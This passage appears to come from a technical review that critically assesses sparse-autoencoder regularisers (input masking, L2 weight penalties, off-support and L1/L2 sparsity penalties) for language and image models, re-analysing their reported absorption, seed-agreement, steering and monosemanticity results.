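Activations from damaged passages may contain fewer features, because they have less context to represent. A limit of 20 active latents would then capture a larger share of those features, and the SAE would gain less by switching off a general latent. This would also explain why the SAE reconstructs ordinary text slightly worse, since it has rarely trained on activations with a full context. Training on undamaged but very short passages would help test this, but Narayanaswamy and colleagues report no such experiment.

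### Results on Pythia-160M

Each SAE had 4,096 latents and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. About 150 million of those would have been masks, which probably matters little, because Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs reach most of their performance on many tests by 50 million tokens. The baseline was the same Matryoshka SAE without masking. That is a demanding comparison, as Matryoshka SAEs already have less absorption than other types. (The abstract claims improvements across SAE architectures, but all the reported results are for this one.)

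With an L0 of 20, explained variance fell from 72.2% to 71.3%, which gives an MSE ratio of 1.03. The other columns show the change in each score in percentage points, and higher is better throughout:

| L0 | MSE ratio | Absorption score | Sparse probing | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.03 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.3 | +0.5 |
| 40 | 1.02 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| 80 | 0.99 | +1.8 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
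| 160 | 0.92 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +11.8 |

Masking reduced absorption at every L0. At an L0 of 20, it cut absorption from 13.9% to 11.5%, a relative reduction of 17%. At 40, 80 and 160, the relative reductions were 22%, 33% and 22%. Narayanaswamy and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as L0 rises, but the baseline also has less absorption to remove, and in relative terms the benefit doesn't fade.

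The other tests are less favourable to masking. Narayanaswamy and colleagues write that it consistently improves all metrics, but it did worse in four of the 16 cells. Lower error also did not bring better probing. Probing accuracy rose by about two points at the two settings where the error increased, but by less than 0.1 points at an L0 of 160, where the error fell by 8%. The large gains at high L0 are all on SCR, one of the two metrics that Chanin's audit recommends abandoning.

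The error may be lower at an L0 of 160 because the true L0 is higher than the nominal one, which is the only one reported. If the SAE's fixed inference threshold was set using corrupted text, ordinary text might push more latents over it. Based on how the baseline improves between L0s of 80 and 160, a true L0 of about 180 would explain both the lower error and the small gain in absorption.

A higher true L0 can't fully explain the gain in absorption at an L0 of 20. The true L0 would have to be about 27 to match that gain, but explained variance should then have risen by about two points, and it fell by one.

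Narayanaswamy and colleagues report no seeds or error bars, so each score probably comes from a single training run. They don't say how many latents the probes used, though accuracies in the seventies suggest one. In Chanin's audit, one-latent scores had to differ by 3.5 points before the difference was unlikely to be noise, and the gains here are about two points. The evidence for an effect on absorption is stronger because absorption moved the same way at all four L0 values, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if masking had no effect.

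Even the absorption gain may be smaller than it looks. The score's name, "mean full absorption", suggests that it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off. If so, an SAE in which that latent stays on at a fifth of its normal strength would count as free of absorption. Masking could then improve the score by turning full absorption into partial absorption.

### Results on Gemma-2-2B

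Karvonen and colleagues found that the tests based on labelled concepts, including absorption and probing, behave quite differently on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They suspect that the smaller model represents the concepts only weakly, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma. The results for masking are more mixed there:

| L0 | MSE ratio | Absorption score | Sparse probing | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
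| 20 | 1.01 | +3.8 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 0.99 | +1.4 | +4.0 | −0.4 | +7.1 |
| 80 | 0.99 | −1.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 160 | 0.96 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −1.6 | +4.3 |

Masking did worse in nine of the 16 cells. All eight explained variances for Gemma are exact multiples of 1/256, probably because the software stored them in a low-precision number format. At L0 values of 20, 40 and 80, the masked SAE and the baseline are one rounding step apart. The true difference could be anything from almost zero to nearly two steps, so these three ratios can't be distinguished from 1. Only the ratio at an L0 of 160 is clearly below 1, between 0.95 and 0.97.

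The largest drop in absorption from masking on either model was at an L0 of 20, from 9.2% to 5.4%, but probing accuracy didn't rise. At 80 and 160, the baseline had only about 1% absorption, which left little room for improvement, and at 80 masking raised it to 2.7%.

Masking improved the probing score by 4.0 points at an L0 of 40, which is above Chanin's threshold. However, the masked SAEs scored 74.2%, 77.3%, 74.2% and 75.4% at the four L0 values, so the score at 40 is noticeably higher than its neighbours. There is no obvious reason why masking would help only at 40, and a single lucky run is at least as likely as a real effect.

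### The masking rate

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also varied the masking rate on Pythia-160M at an L0 of 20. The last column divides the rise in the absorption score by the fall in explained variance, each measured from the row above:

| Masking rate | Explained variance | MSE ratio | Absorption score | Gain per point of variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.17% | 1 | 86.1 | |
| 0.2 | 71.86% | 1.01 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
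| 0.3 | 71.27% | 1.03 | 88.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 69.54% | 1.09 | 89.6 | 0.7 |

Each increase in the masking rate raises the absorption score by a little over one point, but the last increase reduces explained variance by more than five times as much as the first. The gain in absorption score is roughly proportional to the masking rate, while the added error grows somewhat faster than the square of the rate. This resembles the earlier result for small penalties, but these rates are too high for the approximation used there to explain it. No runs were repeated, but all four absorption scores are in the expected order, which is some reassurance because unrelated scores would fall in that order one time in 24.

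Narayanaswamy and colleagues' sweep covers only two metrics, and a masking rate of 0.3 is the best on neither, although they chose it as the best across all metrics. A rate of 0.2 achieves just over half the reduction in absorption that 0.3 does, with about a third of the added error. The sweep doesn't include probing, so it can't show whether the further reduction in absorption at 0.3 is useful.

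Increasing L0 also reduces absorption. Based on interpolation between the baselines at L0 values of 20 and 40, an unmasked SAE with about 27 active latents would match the absorption score of the masked SAE with 20, and it would explain about 74% of the variance instead of 71%. Masking is therefore preferable only if the seven extra latents would be a problem, for instance for someone who reads the active latents by hand. Another regulariser may avoid the added error. *C²R* (Jin, 2026) reports that a penalty for inconsistency across samples reduces absorption while preserving reconstruction.

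### Probes on raw activations

The last experiment tested probes on data that differed systematically from their training data. It used eight datasets and an L0 of 20. Masking raised the average AUROC by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. By a rough calculation, with 300 test examples per dataset and scores around 0.75, the eight-dataset average has a standard error of one percentage point. Testing both SAEs on the same examples cancels some of that error, but the Pythia gain in particular could still be chance.

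Probes trained directly on the language model's activations did better than both SAEs on both models. Narayanaswamy and colleagues show this gap in a chart without giving its size. They call these probes oracles, which is misleading because an oracle normally has information that nobody would have in practice. These probes need only the same labelled examples as the SAE probes, and no SAE.

Beating a baseline SAE is a weaker result than beating raw activations. An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't add information and usually loses some. Suppose the baseline SAE scores 0.70, the masked SAE 0.72 and the raw activations 0.80. Masking has then recovered only a fifth of the score lost by using an SAE.

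SAE probes could still outperform methods that use raw activations if the SAE's code made the information easier to learn from. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They compared two sets of methods. The first had five ordinary methods on raw activations, such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours, and the second had those five plus SAE probes. For each task, they chose the method from each set that did best on validation data, then compared the two on separate test data. Choosing on validation data avoids the mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test.

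With plenty of balanced data, the second practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when training examples were few or one class was rare, but found no improvement on average in those cases either. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training labels were wrong and did worse when the test data had shifted.

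The eight shifted datasets in the masking experiment come from this study. Three change the language of the test examples. In one, the probe must detect the phrase "living room", and the best latent had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it was active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. Masking seems unlikely to fix this, since hiding "living" or "room" does nothing to connect the phrase with its translation. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report only the average over the eight datasets, which doesn't show whether masking helped with language, altered names or something else.

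How often SAE probes win also depends on the strength of the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues first compared probes that read only the last token of each text, and the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The SAE probes won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while the raw-activation probes still read a single token. When the raw-activation probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

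An early web post from the project, by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, argued that probing might be a real use for SAEs. After comparing SAEs with better baselines, they added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative", and that logistic regression had matched SAEs even on the case studies that first excited them.

Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question, objects that such evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly use clean labels and data that hardly shifts. Kantamneni and colleagues did test noisy labels and shifted data, but they used only eight shifted datasets and corrupted the labels at random.

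One of their own results gives the objection some support. A single latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences seemed to differ from the labels in a standard grammar dataset where those labels were wrong. They had three language models label 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and the majority label differed from the dataset's for 25% of them. On those sentences, the latent matched the majority label far more often than logistic regression on raw activations did, even though the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set.

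## An L2 penalty on the weights

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn noticeably different latents if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to set these weights. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, only 30% of the latents had a close counterpart in the other SAE. A latent that appears in one run but not another is a weak basis for claims about how the language model works.

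Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs agree by penalising large weights, a standard technique in other kinds of neural network. For a Top-k SAE the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

where each squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the weights in the matrix. On a small language model, the penalty greatly increased the share of live latents that recur across seeds, and it doubled the reported rate of steering success. It also killed about nine latents in ten.

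### How an encoder penalty kills latents

These SAEs keep every decoder column at unit length, so the decoder's sum of squares is constant, equal to the number of latents, and the L2 penalty affects only the encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) explains that a decoder penalty can stop an SAE from avoiding a sparsity penalty by rescaling, but the unit-length columns already prevent this.

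An L2 penalty on the encoder weights pushes each encoder row towards the direction of its decoder column. Suppose a latent has a unit-length decoder column $d$ and should take the value $a$ when the activation contains $a\,d$. Its encoder row $w$ must then satisfy $w \cdot d = 1$, so $w = d + u$ with $u$ orthogonal to $d$, and its squared length is $1 + \lVert u\rVert^2$. The penalty pushes $u$ towards zero. This is a drawback when $u$ is useful, for instance when it cancels the influence of another feature that overlaps with $d$.

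The penalty should also slightly discourage absorption. In the earlier example with "short", the general latent had the encoder row $f_1 - \delta f_2$. If the decoder columns are rescaled to unit length, the squared lengths of the two encoder rows add up to $2 + 2\delta^2$, which is smallest when there is no absorption ($\delta = 0$). Jedryszek and Crook don't report testing for absorption, so this remains a prediction.

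The penalty also shrinks latents, and it shrinks rare ones most. Suppose that a latent's row is $c\,d$ and that nothing else interferes. Let $s$ be the feature's squared strength averaged over all inputs, including those where it is absent. Training then minimises

$$s(1-c)^2 + \lambda c^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad c = \frac{s}{s + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature with a squared strength of 4 that appears in 1% of inputs has $s = 0.04$, and its latent keeps 80% of its proper value. If the same feature appeared in only 0.01% of inputs, its latent would keep 4%. A Top-k SAE will usually select another latent over one with such small values.

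Once a latent drops out of the top $k$, it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such latents as stuck and lists methods that revive them, such as an extra loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. A weight penalty has the opposite effect, because its gradient is the only one that still reaches the dead latent's encoder row, and it shrinks that row towards zero.

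Even a tiny penalty may be enough to shrink a dead latent's weights to zero. Most SAE code trains with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent size. If Jedryszek and Crook also used Adam, a dead latent's weights would shrink by about the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of $\lambda$. Pythia-70M's activations have 512 coordinates, so a row of unit length has weights of about 0.04. At a learning rate of 0.0003, those weights would reach zero in roughly 150 steps.

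### Handwritten digits

Jedryszek and Crook first tried the penalty on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents, twice the number of pixels, and counted shared latents with the strict test from Paulo and Belrose. That test pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise their total similarity, once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. A latent is shared if both pairings give it the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

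With unit-length decoder columns and the encoder and decoder initialised in the same directions, the L2 penalty raised the shared fraction from 1.7% to 12.5% of all latents, or to 22.5% of live latents. An L1 penalty on the weights reached 14.1% by either measure, so L2 gave a higher fraction only when dead latents were excluded. But the L2 penalty lowered the share of latents with any decoder match above 0.7 from 48% to 43%.

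They also measured reconstruction on 250 images while keeping only some of the latents. In the L2 SAE, a small group of latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns were closely aligned accounted for most of the reconstruction, and these latents looked like clean strokes and curves. The errors are shown only in box plots, which are too coarse to calculate an MSE ratio from.

### Agreement between seeds on Pythia-70M

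Jedryszek and Crook ran their main experiments on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters. They trained Top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents from three seeds at four values of $k$ between 40 and 320, but measured steering only at $k = 40$.

| Measure | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Live latents shared across seeds | under 2% | about 35% |
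| Average cosine with the best match | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |
| Sampled latents with a valid explanation | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful steering attempts | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |

The number of live latents under the penalty varied with $k$ and was sometimes only about 1,000.

The percentages exaggerate the gain in agreement because they are shares of very different totals. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330 latents, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the penalty at most roughly doubled the number of reproducible latents. With 1,000 live latents, 35% would be 350, which is hardly any increase. Most of the rise from 2% to 35% occurred because latents that did not recur disappeared.

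The baseline's agreement is also unusually low. In SAEs with twice as many latents, trained on Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents were shared. Random directions in 512 dimensions would have an average best-match cosine of about 0.18, so the baseline's figure of at most 0.32 isn't far above chance. Short training may be one reason, since Paulo and Belrose found that agreement rises as training continues. A regulariser has much more room to raise agreement on such an SAE than on one that already has 42% agreement.

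Another possible reason is the way Jedryszek and Crook count live latents. They treat a latent as live if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder column is above 0.1. The row and column start out pointing the same way, so a baseline latent that never fired and never changed would have a cosine of 1 and count as live. The penalty would shrink such a latent to zero, removing it from the count. However, all 300 sampled baseline latents had valid explanations, which suggests few were dead, unless the sampling skipped dead ones.

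### The steering result

To test steering, Jedryszek and Crook added five times a latent's decoder column to the activations while the model wrote, and compared the result with unsteered text. GPT-5.1 rated which text was closer to the latent's explanation from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no meaningful change and 4 or 5 counted as a success. The rise in the success rate from 6.3% to 13.0% was statistically significant in their test (p < 0.0001).

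The two rates cover different kinds of sample, though. The baseline rate comes from 900 attempts, three for each of 300 latents, while the regularised rate comes from 555 attempts, three for each of the 185 latents with a valid explanation. The other 115 regularised latents were left out because the judge had no concept to look for.

Counting all attempts with those 115 latents as failures gives a lower bound on the success rate, which is not in the paper, of 72 in 900, or 8.0%, against the baseline's 6.3%. The difference is 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +4.0 (p ≈ 0.17), so it could easily be due to chance. Three attempts with the same latent are also likely to have similar results, which further weakens the evidence.

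Which rate matters depends on how someone uses the SAE. A person who only ever steers with explained latents can ignore the unexplained ones, and for that person 13.0% is the relevant figure. It would remain significant (p ≈ 0.01) even if the three attempts with each latent always had the same result. But there are far fewer latents to choose from. If the samples were typical of the live latents, the baseline SAE would contain roughly 1,040 that steer successfully and the regularised one roughly 140. (Some of the 1,040 may duplicate one another.)

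Jedryszek and Crook steer by adding a single decoder column to the activation, so the rest of the dictionary has no influence on the text. The penalty therefore can't help at $k = 40$ by removing redundant directions that might interfere with steering, as they suggest it does. Removing latents can only change which ones are sampled. If the remaining latents are the more frequent and influential ones, the average success rate would rise even though no individual latent had become better at steering.

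They also report that a latent's explanation score predicts steering success better with the penalty. The rank correlation rose from 0.060 to 0.144, which is still weak. The reported p-values are about what 900 and 555 independent observations would give, although the steering attempts came from only 300 and 185 latents. The difference between the two correlations is not significant even with the larger sample sizes (p ≈ 0.12), and with one observation per latent its p-value would be about 0.37.

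### Steering compared with prompting

Jedryszek and Crook compared SAEs only with each other. On AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark from Wu and colleagues (2025), SAEs did worse than several simple methods and much worse than a prompt that asked for the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen argue in *Steering LLMs?* (2026) that this result understates how well SAEs steer, because it depended on poorly chosen latents and unreliable labels.

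They used published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and labelled the latents with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They applied a filter that favoured latents with a strong effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

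With these changes, several sites produced latents that steered about as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of extra weights, did in AxBench. Prompting still did better, as the paper acknowledges. According to the paper's subtitle, SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but the text describes their performance only as close to LoRA's. The method also did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

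The SAEs were the same kind as before, so the improvement came from choosing and labelling latents. Even with their old labels, the selected latents steered better than random ones. This makes it more plausible that selection also explains the gain from the L2 penalty. A practitioner who wants better steering could filter the latents of an ordinary SAE and keep the rest of the dictionary for other uses.

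AxBench also has a stricter standard for success. It scores each text from 0 to 2 on fluency, how well it follows the instruction, and presence of the concept, then takes the harmonic mean, so a zero on any criterion makes the overall score zero. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a user asked for sights in Montgomery, Alabama, and a model steered towards "China" described Beijing. The text scored 2 for the concept but 0 overall. The test on Pythia-70M would probably have counted this text as a success, because that test measured only whether the text had moved towards the concept.

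### The unknown reconstruction error

Jedryszek and Crook's paper gives no MSE or explained variance for the language-model SAEs, so the MSE ratio is unknown. It shows a cross-entropy score only as one axis of charts that rescale every measure, and readers can't recover the original values from them.

The charts support a claim that regularised SAEs are often Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other SAE is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This is easy to achieve by chance with four measures (including SCR and TPP) and only 24 combinations of $k$ and $\lambda$ per architecture. If all the scores were random and independent, about 12 of the 24 combinations would be Pareto-optimal, and most of those would be regularised because 20 of the 24 have a penalty.

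Evidence from other SAEs doesn't determine the ratio either. If each halving of the number of latents raised the error by about as much as it did in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiments, going from 16,384 latents to 1,699 would give a ratio of about 1.5 to 1.7, not counting any increase from shrinkage.

That estimate assumes the lost latents were as useful as the rest, and they may not have been. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 Top-k SAEs on GPT-2 from different seeds. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. Removing unstable latents barely changed the reconstruction or the language model's loss, even when they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. In *SplInterp* (2025), weight decay, which also pulls weights towards zero, had very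 little effect on the final error of ReLU and Top-k SAEs.

However, only about 10% of the GPT-2 latents were unstable, while the L2 penalty killed about 90% of those on Pythia-70M. Some latents that appear in only one SAE are also easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An explanation of this latent predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1, but its closest match in the other SAE responded to something else.

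### A smaller dictionary as the missing control

Jedryszek and Crook say the next experiment should compare an SAE with 1,699 live latents to an unregularised SAE of the same size. Without this comparison, we cannot tell whether the penalty improves latents or just reduces their number.

On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs share a larger fraction of their latents, so a smaller baseline would probably narrow the gap. They also found that the latents that fire least often are the least likely to be shared. The shrinkage formula predicts that the penalty removes exactly those latents, and removing them would raise the shared fraction even if the remaining latents hadn't changed.

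Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed effects of dictionary size. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents lowered the stable share from 68% to 51% on layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, but raised it from 42% to 63% on layer 4 of Pythia-160M. Their matching rule allows several latents to have the same partner, which makes agreement easier in a large dictionary, and all their SAEs had far more than 1,699 latents.

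If a small baseline agreed across seeds and steered just as well, the L2 penalty would be an inefficient way to choose the number of latents. If the baseline did worse, the penalty would have a real advantage, perhaps because the latents that remain come from a large pool of candidates. For steering, a check that needs less compute would be to repeat the test on a sample of the existing baseline's 1,699 most active latents.

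### Other routes to agreement between seeds

Seed stability doesn't require losing most of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. The MSE ratios here follow from their explained variances, with the Top-k SAE at $k = 64$ as the baseline:

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | MSE ratio | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
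| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 1 | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 1.07 | 62% | 3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 1.15 | 72% | 3% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 1.28 | 62% | 5% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 1.55 | 81% | 0.3% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once. Its stable share is 20 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and its error is 15% higher. The ReLU SAE's stable share is another nine points higher, but its error is 55% above the baseline's.

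Greater stability doesn't always mean better latents. Lowering $k$ from 64 to 32 increased agreement, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy experiments, an L0 that was too low made latents mix several features. That mixing follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so SAEs trained with different seeds could learn the same wrong latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also tried changing how the loss measures error. Ordinary MSE is dominated by the directions in which activations vary most, so an SAE has little reason to settle on particular latents for the rest. A Mahalanobis loss gives each direction a weight according to its variance. With $r = \hat{x} - x$ and the covariance matrix of the activations $\Sigma$, they minimised

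$$r^\top(\Sigma + \epsilon I)^{-\alpha}\,r$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary squared error. With $\alpha = 1$, an error along a direction with variance 100 counts about a hundredth as much as an equal error along a direction with variance 1.

Raising $\alpha$ reduced the number of unstable latents but considerably lowered explained variance. Gerasimov and colleagues show this drop only in a chart. Part of the drop follows from the new loss, which neglects the high-variance directions that explained variance mostly depends on. The drop may therefore overstate the harm to the language model. Delisle and Tan's whitened SAE for Qwen, trained in a closely related way, disturbed the model less than the standard SAE did, despite having higher error.

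The last approach leaves the loss unchanged and combines several SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the decoder columns of SAEs trained from different seeds, dropped near-duplicates and estimated how often each remaining column recurred. They built a new SAE from the 16,384 most reproducible columns and trained it for a further 2 million tokens. Its explained variance was nearly the same as the baseline's, so the MSE ratio was close to 1.

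On *SAEBench*, one-latent probe accuracy was 0.673 for the pooled SAE and 0.656 for a standard SAE. By the threshold in Chanin's audit, the difference would need to be about twice as large to be unlikely to be noise. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while SCR and TPP fell slightly. The extra training also made some latents less reproducible than they were at the start, which suggests that latents specific to one seed contribute something to reconstruction.

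Pooling takes more computation because it requires training several source SAEs, each on a billion tokens. A few sources are enough to find mostly reproducible columns, but even four quadruple the training compute. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their result holds for pooled SAEs and doesn't show that a single training run could be as stable without a higher reconstruction error.

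## Extra sparsity penalties on Top-k autoencoders for images

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini looked for the penalty weight that gave the most coherent latents without raising reconstruction error above the baseline's. The regularisers described so far were applied without such a limit.

The experiments used Top-k SAEs trained on the outputs of three image models, each of which turns a whole image into one vector. CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from captioned images, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned from images with class labels. The SAEs had 8,192 latents and a $k$ of 32, 64 or 128. Their training images came from either ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, or Open Images, with about 507,000 photographs that are more varied.

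### The two penalties

A Top-k SAE calculates a value for every latent, but only the $k$ largest reach the decoder. The rejected values can therefore be large without affecting the reconstruction error. Both penalties act on the values before this selection.

The off-support penalty adds up the values that the Top-k step rejects. The L1/L2 penalty covers rejected and selected values alike and divides their sum by the square root of their sum of squares. If $a_j$ is the value of latent $j$ before selection, $S$ is the set of selected latents and $M$ is the set of latents that the penalty may touch, then for one image

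$$R_{\text{off}} = \sum_{j \in M,\ j \notin S} a_j, \qquad R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} a_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{j \in M} a_j^2}}$$

and training averages the penalty over the images in a batch.

Suppose an image has five latents with values 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, and $k = 2$. Other images in the batch select the third and fourth latents, but none selects the fifth, so $M$ excludes it. The off-support penalty is $2 + 2 = 4$, and the L1/L2 penalty is $13/\sqrt{49}$, or about 1.86.

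The square of the L1/L2 ratio is a rough count of the latents in use, because $n$ equal values give a ratio of $\sqrt{n}$. This count is 3.4 in the example. If both rejected 2s were zero, the off-support penalty would fall to zero and the count would drop to 2.0. Doubling every value would double the off-support penalty but leave the ratio at 1.86, so an SAE can't reduce the ratio just by shrinking its whole code.

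The derivative of the L1/L2 penalty shows that it shrinks values below $\sum a_j^2 / \sum a_j$ and increases those above it. Here that threshold is 3.8, so the 5 and the 4 grow while the 2s shrink. In a larger code, some selected values can also fall below the threshold and shrink. For CLIP at $k = 64$, Jacquier and colleagues found that the L1/L2 penalty made the largest activation much larger and the rest fall off faster, while the off-support penalty left the selected values almost unchanged.

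Restricting the penalty to $M$ protects latents like the fifth one. It gets no gradient from the reconstruction error in this batch, so a penalty would only push it towards zero, much as the L2 penalty on the weights did to dead latents. The penalty still applies to rare latents in some batches, but only when they also get a gradient from the reconstruction error. With 2,048 images per batch, a latent that is active on one image in 10,000 would belong to $M$ in about a fifth of batches.

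Removing the restriction was very damaging in some settings. With the off-support penalty on CLIP and Open Images at $k = 32$, dead latents rose from 40 to 2,514, nearly a third of the dictionary. At $k = 128$ on the ViT, they rose by 12 at most. (These runs used one seed.)

The Top-k SAE penalty computes its ratio across the latents for each image. This encourages each image to use few latents, but does not necessarily make any latent more coherent. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) computes a similar ratio for each latent across many inputs, which directly encourages the latent to respond to few of them.

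### The Monosemanticity Score

A latent is monosemantic if it responds to a single concept. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score for this that needs no labels. An image model, the judge, turns each test image into a vector, and the score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another:

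$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<i'} w_i\, w_{i'}\, s_{ii'}}{\sum_{i<i'} w_i\, w_{i'}}$$

Here $s_{ii'}$ is the cosine similarity between images $i$ and $i'$, and $w_i$ is the latent's activation on image $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The original paper prints a different denominator, the number of image pairs, but that would give sparse latents scores near zero, and the paper reports scores up to 1.00.)

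Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.5 on two pictures of parrots and 0.1 on a picture of a ruler. If the parrot pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler picture, the score is $0.465/0.65$, or about 0.72. If the latent stopped responding to the ruler, the score would be 0.9.

To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. When the score was based on a CLIP model, it matched the majority of three people in 55% of cases where the two latents' scores differed by less than 0.1, which is barely better than guessing. Agreement rose to 81% for differences of 0.1 to 0.2 and to 93% for 0.2 to 0.3.

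The score also depends heavily on which model is the judge. The coordinates of a CLIP model, without an SAE, averaged 0.48 when another CLIP model was the judge and 0.01 when the judge was DINOv2, which was trained only on images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute such differences to how tightly a model's vectors cluster. In their tests, pairs of images had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 under CLIP and 0.07 under DINOv3.

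Jacquier and colleagues scored each SAE using its own image model. Scores can therefore be compared between a penalised SAE and its baseline on the same model, but not between CLIP and the ViT.

### Choosing λ under a fixed error limit

The selection rule can be written as

$$\max_{\lambda}\ \text{MS}(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{MSE}(\lambda) \le \text{MSE}(0)$$

with both quantities measured on validation images. The main text asks only for reconstruction "on par" with the baseline, while the appendix requires the error to be no worse. Jacquier and colleagues searched separately for each image model, dataset, $k$ and penalty, and the chosen values of $\lambda$ ranged from 0.00008 to 0.02.

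Suppose three values of $\lambda$ gave scores of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56, with MSE ratios of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.04. The rule would choose the second, and the paper would report a gain with no loss of accuracy and leave out the third. The paper says that the penalties improve monosemanticity "at no cost to reconstruction quality", but the lack of added error is mostly a consequence of the rule. Even a penalty that raised the error at every strength would seem to add almost none, because the rule would set $\lambda$ close to zero. Its weakness would show up as a lack of improvement in the score.

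The experiment measures how far monosemanticity can rise before the reconstruction error exceeds the baseline's. A poorly trained baseline has a higher error, which leaves more room for that rise. The penalised SAEs were tuned by a search over $\lambda$, but the paper reports no comparable tuning of the baseline's learning rate or other settings.

In a sweep over $\lambda$ on Open Images at $k = 64$, reconstruction error and monosemanticity both changed smoothly. Monosemanticity improved over a wide range of values, so the gains don't depend on one particular choice of $\lambda$. With a stronger penalty, the error eventually rose above the limit. Monosemanticity also reached a peak, and increasing $\lambda$ past that point brought no further gain.

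The same sweep included an ordinary L1 penalty on both selected and rejected values. With this penalty, error rose much faster, because it shrinks the values that the decoder uses, and the best monosemanticity was lower. The paper charts these sweeps without listing the numbers, and it doesn't report how much monosemanticity improves for a 5% increase in error.

### Monosemanticity at the baseline's error

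These are the results at $k = 32$, with MSE ratios calculated from the reported explained variance:

| Image model | Dataset | Baseline score | Off-support: MSE ratio | Off-support: score | L1/L2: MSE ratio | L1/L2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 0.498 | 1.00 | 0.526 | 0.99 | 0.503 |
| CLIP | Open Images | 0.416 | 1.00 | 0.445 | 0.98 | 0.425 |
| SigLIP2 | ImageNet | 0.586 | 1.00 | 0.594 | 1.00 | 0.586 |
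| SigLIP2 | Open Images | 0.536 | 0.99 | 0.546 | 0.98 | 0.538 |
| ViT | ImageNet | 0.346 | 0.98 | 0.474 | 0.89 | 0.414 |
| ViT | Open Images | 0.189 | 1.00 | 0.290 | 0.93 | 0.265 |

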